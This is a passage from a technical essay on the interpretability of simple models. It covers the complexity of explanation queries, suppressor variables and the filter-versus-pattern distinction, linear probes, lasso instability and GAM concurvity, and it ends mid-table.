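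People predicted the direction of a change slightly better with the linearised model than with the logistic model (95 percent confidence interval for the difference in the share of correct answers, 0.03 to 0.16). The advantage was larger when they predicted the size of the change (0.23 to 0.50). Most answers about size were correct for the linearised model, while for the logistic model "don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers and then correct ones. When asked which model was easier to use, 13 people chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic model, but slightly more chose neither. So people who were mostly right about the linearised model often did not feel that they understood it.

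This is good evidence that professionals cannot estimate probabilities from a list of logistic weights, even when there are only three. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' further claim that the weights mislead, because people who answered "don't know" had noticed that they could not tell. The design also favoured the linearised model, because participants had to guess the form of each model from examples, and a straight line is easier to guess than an S-curve. Someone with a calculator who knew that Model B was a logistic regression could have answered every question exactly. The linearised model's advantage on direction is also odd, because linearising leaves the sign of every weight unchanged, so the right answer was the same for both models.

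The sample was small and consisted of volunteers from one firm. The study measured quick arithmetic with weights, which is close to what simulatability means but fairly different from using a model to make a decision. It covered only two features and only straight-line effects, and the researchers suggest testing the curves of additive models next. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had earlier tested people on linear models with two and eight features, but those models predicted quantities, so they had no S-curve that could confuse participants.

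The linearised model is almost as accurate as the original. On public datasets of consumer credit and company bankruptcy, its ability to rank risky cases above safe ones fell by about 0.003 at most, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average gap between predicted risks and actual frequencies grew by about 0.005, and the largest gap by about 0.03. A more serious problem is that every risk below 7 percent becomes 0 and every risk above 93 percent becomes 1. On loans from the company Lending Club, about 80 percent of the linearised additive models' predictions were exactly 0 or 1. A lender could not tell a borrower with a 1 percent risk from one with a 6 percent risk, although the second is six times as likely to default. A feature also no longer has the same effect for everyone once risks are cut off at 0 and 1. If a person at 1 percent gains one unit of Alice and Bob's feature, the logistic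 risk rises to 4.8 percent and the linearised risk stays at 0.

### Which questions a computer can answer

People may want to do more with a model than predict its output. A rejected applicant, for example, may ask what would have to change, or which facts decided the outcome. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) turned such questions into exact problems and studied how the time a computer needs to solve them grows with the size of the model. They count one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is easier in this sense. They offer this as a precise definition to compare with common beliefs about interpretability, without claiming that it is the right one.

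Their models take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a bank's scorecard gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for a clean payment record, and the bank approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with only a steady job has 3 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

A single change, either owning a home or having savings, is enough to reverse the decision. For any linear model, a computer can find the fewest changes needed by sorting the available changes by their effect on the score and making the largest first.

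The smallest set of facts needed to settle this decision is that the applicant has no home and no savings. Those two facts suffice because the job and the clean record are worth only 4 points together. Barceló and colleagues call a set of facts that settles the decision a sufficient reason, and sorting finds the smallest one too.

*Of all possible applicants with a steady job, what share would the bank approve?* The share is 75 percent, because six of the eight combinations of the other three features reach 5 points. Sorting does not help answer this question. Sixty free features have more than a billion billion combinations, and no known method quickly gives the exact number that would be approved for every possible set of weights.

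*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) added questions about the whole model, such as whether a feature ever affects a decision. The table combines both sets of results. "Easy" means that the time needed to answer a question grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method can guarantee this. "Harder" marks a still more difficult class within the same row.

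| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *About one decision* | | | |
| Fewest changes that reverse it | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these features settle it? | easy | easy | hard |
| Smallest set of features that settles it | hard | easy | harder |
| Does this feature belong to any minimal set that settles it? | hard | hard | harder |
| Would changing this feature alone reverse it? | easy | easy | easy |
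| Share of cases approved, with some features fixed | easy | hard | hard |
| *About the whole model* | | | |
| Smallest set of features that settles every decision | easy | hard | hard |
| Does this feature ever affect a decision? | easy | hard | hard |
| Would changing this feature alone reverse every decision? | easy | easy | hard |

Most questions about a single decision are easier to answer for linear classifiers than for neural networks. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) found the same for another such question, how much an applicant could change without altering the result. Counting, and two of the three questions about the whole model, are equally hard for both. No question is ever harder for linear classifiers, because a linear classifier is a neural network without hidden layers, so any method that works for all networks also works for it.

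Simple models have no single place in the ranking, because the reversals are between the two kinds of simple model, linear classifiers and decision trees. A linear classifier is better for finding the smallest set of facts behind one decision, while a tree is better for counting and for most questions about the whole model.

The scorecard shows why a linear model is hard to grasp as a whole. A feature can have a non-zero weight and still never affect a decision. The clean record is worth 1 point, so it matters only to applicants whose other points total exactly 4, namely those with a home and savings but no steady job. If the bank raised the threshold to 7, the record would matter only to someone with 6 other points, and no combination of 3, 2 and 2 makes 6. The record could then never change a decision, although its weight would still be 1. With four features, anyone can check this by hand.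 With many features and arbitrary weights, the check is a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem in computer science.

Trees and networks show the opposite pattern. The smallest set of features that determines every decision is easier to find than the smallest set that determines a single decision. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets, while the whole model has exactly one.

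Some models that tie in the table still differ in difficulty. Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes easy for a linear classifier whose weights are small whole numbers, as on most scorecards, but stays hard for networks with such weights. A computer can also closely approximate the count efficiently for any linear classifier but, under standard assumptions, not for networks. Among networks, finding the fewest changes is harder with 36 layers than with 6, under a further assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights.

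For additive models, the answer depends on the features and the curves. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that when each feature has only a few possible values, the fewest changes and the smallest sufficient set are easy to find for every kind of additive model, including EBMs. Both are hard to find for ordinary neural networks and ensembles of trees. When features can take any value, both remain easy to find for a traditional GAM, because a computer can calculate the highest and lowest points of each smooth curve. EBMs lose most of their advantage, and finding the fewest changes becomes as hard for them as for a neural network. This matters less in practice, because EBM software usually sorts values into a limited number of bins first.

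Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz also found that a decision can be harder to explain than the score behind it. If features are independent, Shapley values are easy to compute for a smooth GAM that predicts a quantity, such as a credit score. They become hard to compute when the model compares the same sum with a threshold to give a yes or no, such as whether to approve credit, because that answer doesn't split into one part per feature.

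### Simple models that still need explaining

These results all concern how hard a question is for a computer in the worst case. A scorecard with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible applicants, so a laptop can answer any question in the table by trying them all. But a method that is fast for a computer may take far too long for a person to carry out by hand. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that a model should be called comprehensible only if people can look at it and find a reason for a prediction that is both sufficient and free of unnecessary parts. They tested decision trees and decision lists (chains of if-then-else rules) and concluded that neither qualifies.

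With a tree, the natural explanation is the path from the top to the prediction. In one of their examples, a small tree for the game of noughts and crosses, the path tests five features. Two of them guarantee the prediction whatever the other three are, but to see this a reader has to try all eight combinations of those three. Decision lists are more misleading, because the natural explanation, the rule that produces the prediction, can be wrong. In another example, that rule requires features 2, 4 and 6, but those three don't guarantee the prediction, because an earlier rule would apply instead if features 1 and 3 were both present. A correct minimal reason is that features 4 and 6 are present and 3 is absent, even though the rule requires feature 2 and doesn't mention feature 3.

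Marques-Silva and Ignatiev then measured how much of the obvious explanation was unnecessary in decision trees and decision lists trained on public datasets. On the worst datasets, an average of about 60 percent was unnecessary for trees from one modern tool, and about 50 percent for lists. They also proved that for a decision list it is computationally hard even to decide whether any change to the features could alter the prediction. Their software still removed the redundant parts in a fraction of a second per case, so the theoretical difficulty was not a practical obstacle for models of this size.

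Their standard is strict. If a path has five tests and two would be enough to settle the answer, the full path is still a true and complete account of how the tree reached it, and most neural networks provide nothing comparable. The redundant tests matter more to someone who has to act on the explanation. For example, a rejected applicant who is given five reasons may spend months on one that made no difference.

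Linear models would probably do better than trees by this standard, though Marques-Silva and Ignatiev did not test them. Sorting is enough to find a linear model's smallest sufficient reason. A clerk with a ten-line scorecard could do this on paper by listing the applicant's missing points from largest to smallest, but would need software for this too with the 1,040 features of Lipton's hospital regression.

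## What a weight in a linear model means

A clerk can compute a linear model's output correctly and still misread its weights. Even if a credit model predicts perfectly and the bank has unlimited data, subtracting six points for each late payment doesn't guarantee that late payments are a sign of a worse borrower, though most readers conclude that they are.

### A large weight on an irrelevant feature

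Suppose a bank wants to know how much money an applicant usually keeps in their account. Call this s, measured in hundreds of dollars above or below the average. The bank sees only the balance on the day of the application, x₁, which also depends on how recent the last payday was. Call that part d. The bank can work out d from payroll records, and it uses d as a second feature, x₂:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

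The day people apply has nothing to do with their savings, so s and d are independent. The best model subtracts x₂ from x₁, which gives exactly s. Its weights are (1, −1) and it is never wrong. The two weights are equally large, although x₂ on its own carries no information about s. A bank that had only x₂ could do no better than guess the average for everyone.

The model still needs x₂. If s and d each have variance 1, the best estimate from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with an average squared error of 0.5 instead of 0. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that is unrelated to the target but lets a model cancel noise in another feature.

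Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. A blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees the large weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. The weight on a suppressor, such as sex here, can be positive or negative, and larger or smaller than the weight on the marker, depending on how strongly the noise enters each feature.

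### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met this problem early because they often draw the weights of linear classifiers as maps. A classifier might use electrical readings from the scalp to detect whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Many researchers assumed that the places with large weights were involved in the task. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

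Their simplest example has the same form as the bank example. One sensor picks up the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. In a second example, two sensors have correlated noise and only the first responds to the task. The first sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, the second 0.04, and the best linear combination 0.92. That combination gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Part of the difference is due to scale, because the second sensor's readings vary less. If both sensors were rescaled to the same spread, the second would still have about 0.43 times the weight of the first.

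The same thing can happen with time points. A classifier that compares brain activity before and after a picture appears may put a large weight on the earlier activity, because subtracting this baseline makes the change clearer. Someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that the brain responded to the picture before it appeared.

Haufe and colleagues explain these cases by distinguishing models that extract a signal from models of how the data arose. A backward model computes an estimate of the signal from the measurements:

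ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

They call its list of weights w a filter. A forward model describes how the signal produces the measurements, with one equation per feature:

xⱼ = aⱼŝ + εⱼ

Here εⱼ is whatever else affects feature j. The list a is the pattern, and aⱼ is how strongly the signal appears in feature j, so a pattern can be used to locate the signal. A filter can't be used this way, because each weight has to both strengthen the signal and cancel the noise, and we can't tell from the weight alone how much of it does each.

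The conversion from filter to pattern takes two steps. Multiply the forward equation by ŝ and average over the data. If the noise is uncorrelated with ŝ, its term vanishes, which leaves Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) = aⱼ Var(ŝ). Since ŝ is itself a weighted sum of the features, the left-hand side equals the feature covariances multiplied by the weights. In matrix form,

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the table of covariances between features. For the bank, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The first entry of the pattern is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Var(ŝ) is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the balance alone.

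If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction, and people can read the weights as they usually do. Brain recordings almost never meet this condition, and credit data rarely do, since income, debt and late payments tend to be correlated.

To measure the difference, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an eight-by-eight grid of sensors. The signal made up 10 percent of the data, a distractor that partly overlapped with it 60 percent, and random noise the rest. They trained logistic regressions and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal:

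| Version of logistic regression | Correlation of weights with true pattern |
|---|---|
| No penalty on the weights | 0.44 |
| Lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |

After conversion, all the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. All three versions put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. Those weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so a significance test would have found them significant. Using a sparse model doesn't prevent this, because the lasso keeps a suppressor if it helps prediction enough.

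The simulation shows that large errors are possible, but their size depends on how strong the researchers made the distractor. The researchers also tested the method on real recordings from 59 electrodes on a person who sat in a parked car with closed eyes for five minutes. They extracted five rhythms of the resting brain from these recordings. Electrical activity from one place in the brain spreads smoothly over the scalp, so a map of a real source should look like the field of a single small current. The patterns fitted such a field with correlations from 0.96 to 0.98, while the filters reached only 0.27 to 0.56. All five filters had their largest weights over the middle of the head, although some of the rhythms came from the back.

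The pattern has a drawback, which Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. For a linear model fitted by least squares, it is proportional to each feature's covariance with the target, which an analyst could compute without a model by examining one feature at a time. The pattern therefore describes the data, and it can be non-zero for a feature that the model ignores. If a lasso drops income because debt carries much the same information, income's pattern is still non-zero. A pattern would not have protected anyone in the pneumonia project either, because asthmatics in those records did die less often.

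### How common the problem is

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda objected that such examples assume unusually weak signals. For *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* (2018), they used real recordings from inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient, with 38 usable channels. They invented two experimental conditions and added an artificial signal to some channels in one condition. The background noise and its natural correlations were real, but the researchers knew exactly which channels contained the signal. They varied the signal's strength in 15 steps and the number of channels containing it in 19 steps. They trained a linear SVM and a sparser kernel method that selects channels.

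The methods ranked channels without a signal misleadingly high only when the signal was weak. Such channels rarely reached the top ten, especially when the signal was strong and widespread. The cosine between the SVM's weights and the true signal, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.66 for single moments and 0.84 for whole channels. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes serve as a proxy for the signal. They found that testing channels one at a time, the usual standard of comparison, also produced false positives when signals were strong.

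This is fair evidence that suppressors do not ruin every weight map, but it is weaker than it seems. The same paper reports that in real recordings of this type, often only 2 to 20 percent of channels respond to a given condition. If only two of 38 channels have a signal, at least eight of the top ten in a complete ranking must be false positives, however good the weights are. The reassuring results therefore come mostly from conditions that the researchers describe as uncommon. The researchers also placed the signals without regard to the noise and used data from only one patient.

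The role of signal strength may also be particular to the methods. In Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, the best possible classifier for two features with correlated noise has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its spreads in the two features. The strength of the signal does not appear, so a stronger signal would not shrink the suppressor's weight. An SVM behaves differently because its training prefers short weight vectors. Once the signal alone separates the classes widely, cancelling noise gains it little. A user who wants to read the weights would have to know which situation applies, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that this is "not straightforward" to find out. Computing the pattern as well takes a single matrix multiplication.

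### Is the weight at least true of the model?

A defender of linear models can accept all this and reply that a weight is meant to describe the model, not the world. The bank's model does subtract x₂, so if a clerk raises x₂ by one on the form and leaves x₁ alone, the estimate falls by exactly one. An auditor needs this information to reproduce a decision, and no pattern gives it.

Common tests of importance support this reply. One sets a feature's weight to zero and measures how much worse the predictions become, and another shuffles the feature's values among cases. Wilming and colleagues show that both assign importance to suppressors. In the bank example, the model depends on x₂, so zeroing its weight raises the average squared error from 0 to 1, and shuffling its values raises the error to 2.

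But "the model uses this feature" can mean more than one thing. In the bank example, x₂ cannot change unless x₁ changes too. If payday had been more recent, both would have been higher by the same amount, and the estimate would not have changed. The output is statistically independent of x₂. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue from a similar example that it is unclear what "using a feature" means.

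The ambiguity matters most for protected attributes such as sex or race. Suppose an employer's test scores one group five points lower than equally able people in another group. A model that adds five points for members of the first group corrects the test, but the same weight would favour them if the test were unbiased. An auditor who deleted the weight in the first case would introduce discrimination. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs data on how the test relates to actual ability. The weight alone is enough to judge the model only if the rule being enforced forbids any use of the attribute.

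The reply therefore holds for questions about the arithmetic, but people usually look at weights for other reasons. A loan officer may check whether the weights agree with experience, and could reasonably distrust a perfect model that puts half its weight on payday. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change, but having the bank record a smaller x₂ would raise the estimate without adding to their savings.

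Post-hoc explanations have the same problem. On a linear model, gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights, and Haufe and colleagues list LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations among the other methods that assign importance to suppressors. Linear models and black boxes are therefore equal on this point, except that sparse models leave fewer features to investigate.

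### Shape functions can mislead too

The shape functions of an additive model can cancel noise just as weights can, but a reader who sees a steep curve for payday would infer that payday predicts savings. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends patterns to this case with a method called PatternGAM.

It starts from a fitted GAM and takes the output of one curve, fⱼ(xⱼ), as if it were a single new feature. It then fits a regression that predicts the target from this feature alone, and uses the result to rescale the curve:

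new curve = bⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + dⱼ

The multiplier bⱼ measures how well the curve predicts on its own. For payday it would be zero, so the new curve would be flat. A curve that relates to the target keeps its shape but may become steeper or shallower, or flip upside down if the GAM used the feature in the opposite direction.

Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images for which the researchers know which pixels distinguish the classes. *EXACT* (2024) describes the simplest task, in which one class has a T-shaped figure near the top left and the other an L-shaped figure near the bottom right. In some versions the researchers smooth the background noise, so that pixels just outside a figure share noise with pixels inside it and become suppressors. PatternGAM marked the distinguishing pixels significantly more accurately than popular post-hoc methods and the usual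 reading of the shape functions.

The test favoured PatternGAM in two ways. The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is statistically related to the class, which is the criterion PatternGAM was built to satisfy, and the score did not penalise methods for missing important pixels. The result is therefore good evidence that PatternGAM removes false positives, but weak evidence that it finds everything a reader should know.

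The researchers also applied the method to records behind COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and to MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records. They report that in both datasets it separated real information about the outcome from suppression effects that would mislead someone reading an ordinary GAM. In a model of hospital deaths, they found one feature that predicts death on its own but plays little part in the full model, and another that does not predict death on its own but plays a large part in the model. A third was "somewhat informative but used by the model in the opposite direction". This kind is the most dangerous for a doctor, because the curve slopes the wrong way. The right answer isn't known for these real datasets, so the case studies show that the usual and corrected readings disagree, but they don't prove that the corrected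 one is right.

The criterion itself can be too strict. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a problem in which the class depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Each of the two measured features contains one signal plus noise, and a third feature contains only the noise. Neither signal predicts the class without the other, so an additive model would need a term for the pair. No feature is related to the class on its own, so a rule applied to one feature at a time would dismiss all three. The paper's method avoids this by working in the neighbourhood of one case, where it gives the noise feature zero importance.

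### Why a weight is not an effect

Even without suppressors, a weight can differ from a feature's total effect, because one feature can affect another. In the first section's credit score, income has a weight of 0.5 and the debt percentage a weight of −0.4, and both plausibly matter to repayment. Suppose that every extra thousand dollars of income also lets people lower their debt by half a percentage point. Raising income by a thousand dollars then adds 0.5 points to the score directly and another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points through lower debt, for a total of 0.7. The weight of 0.5 is the effect of income only when the debt percentage stays the same. If debt affects nothing else in the model, its weight of −0.4 is its whole effect.

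The two weights appear in the same formula but mean different things. In 2013 the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the habit of interpreting such weights in the same way. Medical papers often describe their patients in a first table and list all the weights of a regression in a second, which encourages readers to treat every row as the same sort of effect. Researchers usually choose the features so that one weight, for the treatment they are studying, has a causal meaning. They include the other features only to make the comparison between treated and untreated patients fair.

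If a bank left debt out of the same regression, the weight on income would be about 0.7, which is the total effect of income. With debt included, the weight can be read more narrowly as the effect of income at a fixed level of debt, but even that reading is wrong if something outside the model, such as skill with money, affects both debt and repayment.

In the extreme case, a real cause gets a weight of zero. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a brain region that drives a second region, which in turn drives a movement. Once a model has the second region's activity, the first region's activity adds no information about the movement, so its weight is zero even though it started the movement. Patterns do not solve this. If one region drives both the movement and a neighbouring region, the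 neighbour's activity varies with the movement and gets a non-zero pattern, even though it does not cause the movement.

Weichwald and colleagues found one combination that does support causal conclusions, a forward model of an experiment in which the researchers randomise the stimulus. Features that vary with the stimulus must then be its effects. Income in a bank's model and asthma in a hospital's model are not randomised, so reading their weights causally requires a separate argument about what causes what.

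Accounting for the causal relations between features can reverse a conclusion. In a talk on PatternGAM, Clark described work by Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe in which an ordinary Shapley analysis implied that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes. When Martin and Haufe took the causal relations into account, a high index raised the risk, as it does when the index is considered alone.

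### Linear probes in neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks now rely heavily on linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier that uses a network's internal activations to predict some property of the input or of the network's behaviour, such as whether a sentence is true. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that researchers commonly fit probes with logistic regression or a linear SVM. They then often treat the probe's weight vector as the direction in which the network represents the concept. The same reading failed for brain maps, and activations are usually correlated too. Probes are also harder to check than credit models. Doctors could spot the odd weight on asthma because they had expectations about it, but nobody has expectations about the weights in a probe, whose features have no names.

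The November 2026 paper *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measured the difference between filter and pattern. It trained 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to distinguish what it calls recovering states from failed ones. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the weights do contain some of the pattern, but treating them as the pattern would be mostly wrong.

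The pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the average activations of the two classes. This agreement is expected, since for a least-squares probe the two are the same by algebra. The results on stability are more informative. When the researchers trained each probe on five overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions, the median cosine for the weights was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, versus 0.99 for the patterns.

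High accuracy does not guarantee a trustworthy direction either. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of networks that solve puzzles, several probes on mazes were 77.8 to 84.9 percent accurate but found unstable directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests probes by changing the network's activations along the probe's direction and observing the effect. It calls a direction "dead weight" if it has a large weight in the probe but almost no causal influence in the network, and reports that probes without a penalty on their weights tend to favour unfaithful features. One possible reason is how least squares sets the weights. Along each independent axis of variation, the weight equals the covariance with the target divided by the variance of the activations, so an axis along which the activations hardly vary can get a very large weight. A penalty restrains such weights,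 which fits the improvement from 0.44 to 0.76 in the simulated brain data.

Which direction to use depends on the purpose. The probe's weights may be better for a monitor that only has to flag certain states, because training can find a direction that separates the classes better than the difference of their averages does (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). For changing what a network represents, the pattern seems better. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) built a series of directions running gradually from the filter to the pattern. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, results improved steadily as the directions approached the pattern.

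## Equally accurate simple models that disagree

Interpreting a model's weights or curves makes most sense when only one model fits the data well. If ten models predict equally well but give the same features different weights, the weights a person reads depend partly on which model the software happened to return. This is common with simple models, and the lasso is the clearest example.

### Two copies of one feature

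Suppose a bank gets each applicant's debt percentage from two credit bureaus, whose figures x₁ and x₂ are nearly always the same, and the right weight on debt is −0.4. If the two figures were identical, the model could put −0.4 on x₁ and 0 on x₂, −0.2 on each, or 0 on x₁ and −0.4 on x₂. The lasso would not favour any of these three models, because they make the same predictions and have the same penalty. The penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.4λ in each case.

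In practice the two bureaus' figures differ slightly. The bureau whose figures happen to fit the sample of past cases a little better usually gets the weight, and the other gets zero. Another sample could reverse the result. A penalty on squared weights would split the weight evenly, because the penalty is 0.08 for two weights of −0.2 and 0.16 for a single weight of −0.4. This is more stable, but it keeps both copies in the model, so the model is no longer sparse.

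Statisticians had long said that the lasso tends to keep only one of several near-duplicate features. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first proof. They assume that the outcome depends on a hidden quantity and, less strongly, on a visible feature x₃. The analyst has two proxies for the hidden quantity, each equal to it plus a little noise. As the penalty falls from a very high value, features enter the model one by one. With enough data, one of the proxies almost certainly enters first, each with probability one half, and x₃ enters second. The other proxy enters later because the first already explains nearly everything it could add. The proof assumes that the proxies become more alike as the data grow, so it applies to near-duplicates, not to moderately correlated features. The arbitrary choice between proxies doesn't harm prediction,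 because they carry nearly the same information.

### House prices and breast cancer genes

Real datasets contain few exact duplicates of a variable but many variables that can partly stand in for each other, such as a home's floor area and its number of rooms. In *Machine Learning* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2017), Mullainathan and Spiess predicted the logarithm of home values from 150 variables in the American Housing Survey. They divided 51,808 homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a lasso to each group, using the same penalty each time so that tuning could not cause differences between the models. Each model left out more than half of the variables, and the omitted variables changed from group to group with few stable patterns. The share of the variation in prices that the models explained stayed roughly constant.

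An earlier lasso in the same study had not used the number of dining rooms. The ten refits show that, even with thousands of homes, it is unsafe to infer from this that dining rooms hardly affect the price of a house. Mullainathan and Spiess point out that in an ordinary regression, large standard errors on correlated features would be a sign of this problem. The lasso's list of selected features includes no such sign.

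The same problem confused cancer researchers for years. In the early 2000s, several groups published lists of genes whose activity predicted how breast cancer patients would fare. One list had 456 genes and another 231, but only 17 genes were on both. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) ruled out the obvious explanations, which were differences in patients, laboratories and methods, by using one dataset, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes, and one published method. The method ranks genes by their correlation with survival and builds a classifier from the top 70.

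The researchers repeatedly picked 77 of the 96 patients and made a new list of 70 genes each time. Any two selections had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the researchers drew patients with replacement, to imitate independent groups, the average overlap fell to 12.2. They then kept the original patients and built classifiers from genes further down the ranking. Seven other sets of 70 genes, including those ranked 701 to 770, predicted survival as well as the top 70.

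Ein-Dor and colleagues explain this with simple statistics. More than a thousand genes were related to survival, and the leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.1, which is enough to reorder the list. The method scored each gene separately, without the lasso. So replacing a model's weights with one-at-a-time correlations, as the patterns in the previous section effectively do, helps with suppressor variables but does not make a ranking stable.

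Consistent predictions require far fewer patients than consistent explanations. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* pooled 1,418 tumour samples from eight datasets. With 200 to 300 samples, separately derived gene lists gave the same predicted outcome 90 to 95 percent of the time, but it might take thousands of samples for the lists to share half of their genes.

A gene list's success in prediction also does not show that its genes matter to the disease. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared 47 published lists with random gene sets of the same size. Eleven had a weaker link to survival than the median random set, and only 18 beat the best 5 percent of random sets.

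Gene lists may agree more when compared by groups of genes than by individual genes. According to *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, two well-known lists shared only two genes but 142 groups of genes that earlier research had linked to cancer. This suggests that the lists measure related biological processes, but it isn't evidence that any particular gene on them is important.

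### When the lasso finds the right features

The lasso does find the true features under some conditions, and working through them shows how demanding they are. Take a credit score that truly depends on income (x₁) and years in the current job (x₂), both with positive weights. For simplicity, let them be uncorrelated and put all features on the same scale. The value of the applicant's car (x₃) has no effect of its own, but people with more income and steadier jobs have better cars:

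x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + noise

When the lasso has finished, every feature with a positive weight has the same covariance, c, with the remaining error. The penalty strength λ determines c. No feature outside the model can have a covariance above c, because giving it a small weight would then reduce the squared error by more than it increased the penalty.

Suppose the lasso selected only income and job. Each would have covariance c with the remaining error, so the car's covariance would be 0.6c + 0.6c = 1.2c. This is above the limit, so the lasso has to add the car. More data would not change this, because the problem comes from how the features are related. If the two coefficients were 0.4, the car's covariance would be 0.8c, and the lasso could leave the car out.

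The general rule is the irrepresentable condition, which Peng Zhao and Bin Yu published in 2006. For each irrelevant feature, the analyst predicts it from the relevant ones by linear regression and adds up the coefficients, reversing a coefficient's sign if that relevant feature's true weight is negative. The condition holds if every total lies between −1 and 1. *Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013) notes that if the condition fails, the lasso cannot select the true model. Checking the condition requires knowing which features are relevant. Mullainathan and Spiess think the condition is unrealistic for their house-price data.

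The lasso can select irrelevant features even when all the features are independent of one another. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 cases with 1,000 independent features, of which 200 had a real and very strong effect. When they ranked the features by the size of their weights in an ordinary regression, the 200 real ones came first practically every time. With the lasso, the first irrelevant feature entered the model after only 32 real ones on average. By the time all 200 real features had entered, so had 22 to 54 irrelevant ones.

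The penalty causes this by pulling the weights of real features below their true values, so part of every real effect stays in the remaining error and acts like noise. With 200 such leftovers and 800 irrelevant features, some of the irrelevant ones will resemble the leftovers by chance, even if the outcome contains no noise. Su and colleagues proved that when the share of real features stays fixed as the data grow, no choice of λ keeps both false selections and missed features rare.

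Their result is compatible with earlier theorems that guarantee perfect recovery, because those theorems assume that real features are very rare. For 1,010 cases and 1,000 features, one such theorem allows about 73 real features, far fewer than 200. A bank with 100,000 borrowers and 10 relevant features out of 300 would be well within the limit. Correlated features are therefore a bigger danger for credit models than the effect Su and colleagues found. A geneticist who has data on more genes than patients has to worry about both.

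### Curves that can trade places

A generalized additive model has more freedom than a linear model, and so more ways to give the same predictions. The simplest is to move a constant from one curve to another:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + Δ] + [f₂(x₂) − Δ]

Raising the income curve by two points and lowering the debt curve by two changes no prediction, so the height of a single curve means nothing by itself. Most software fixes this by shifting each curve so that its average over the data is zero. Readers can then interpret the height at any point as a comparison with the average.

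Correlated features cause a harder problem, called concurvity, in which curves of other features can imitate a curve of one feature. Suppose that nearly all of a bank's customers took their first loan at 20, so that the length of a customer's credit history equals their age minus 20. The bank fits three models of default risk. The table shows what age and credit history together contribute to the log-odds of default, counting age from 20:

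| Model | Each year of age | Each year of credit history | Aged 45, first loan at 20 | Aged 45, first loan at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.1 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
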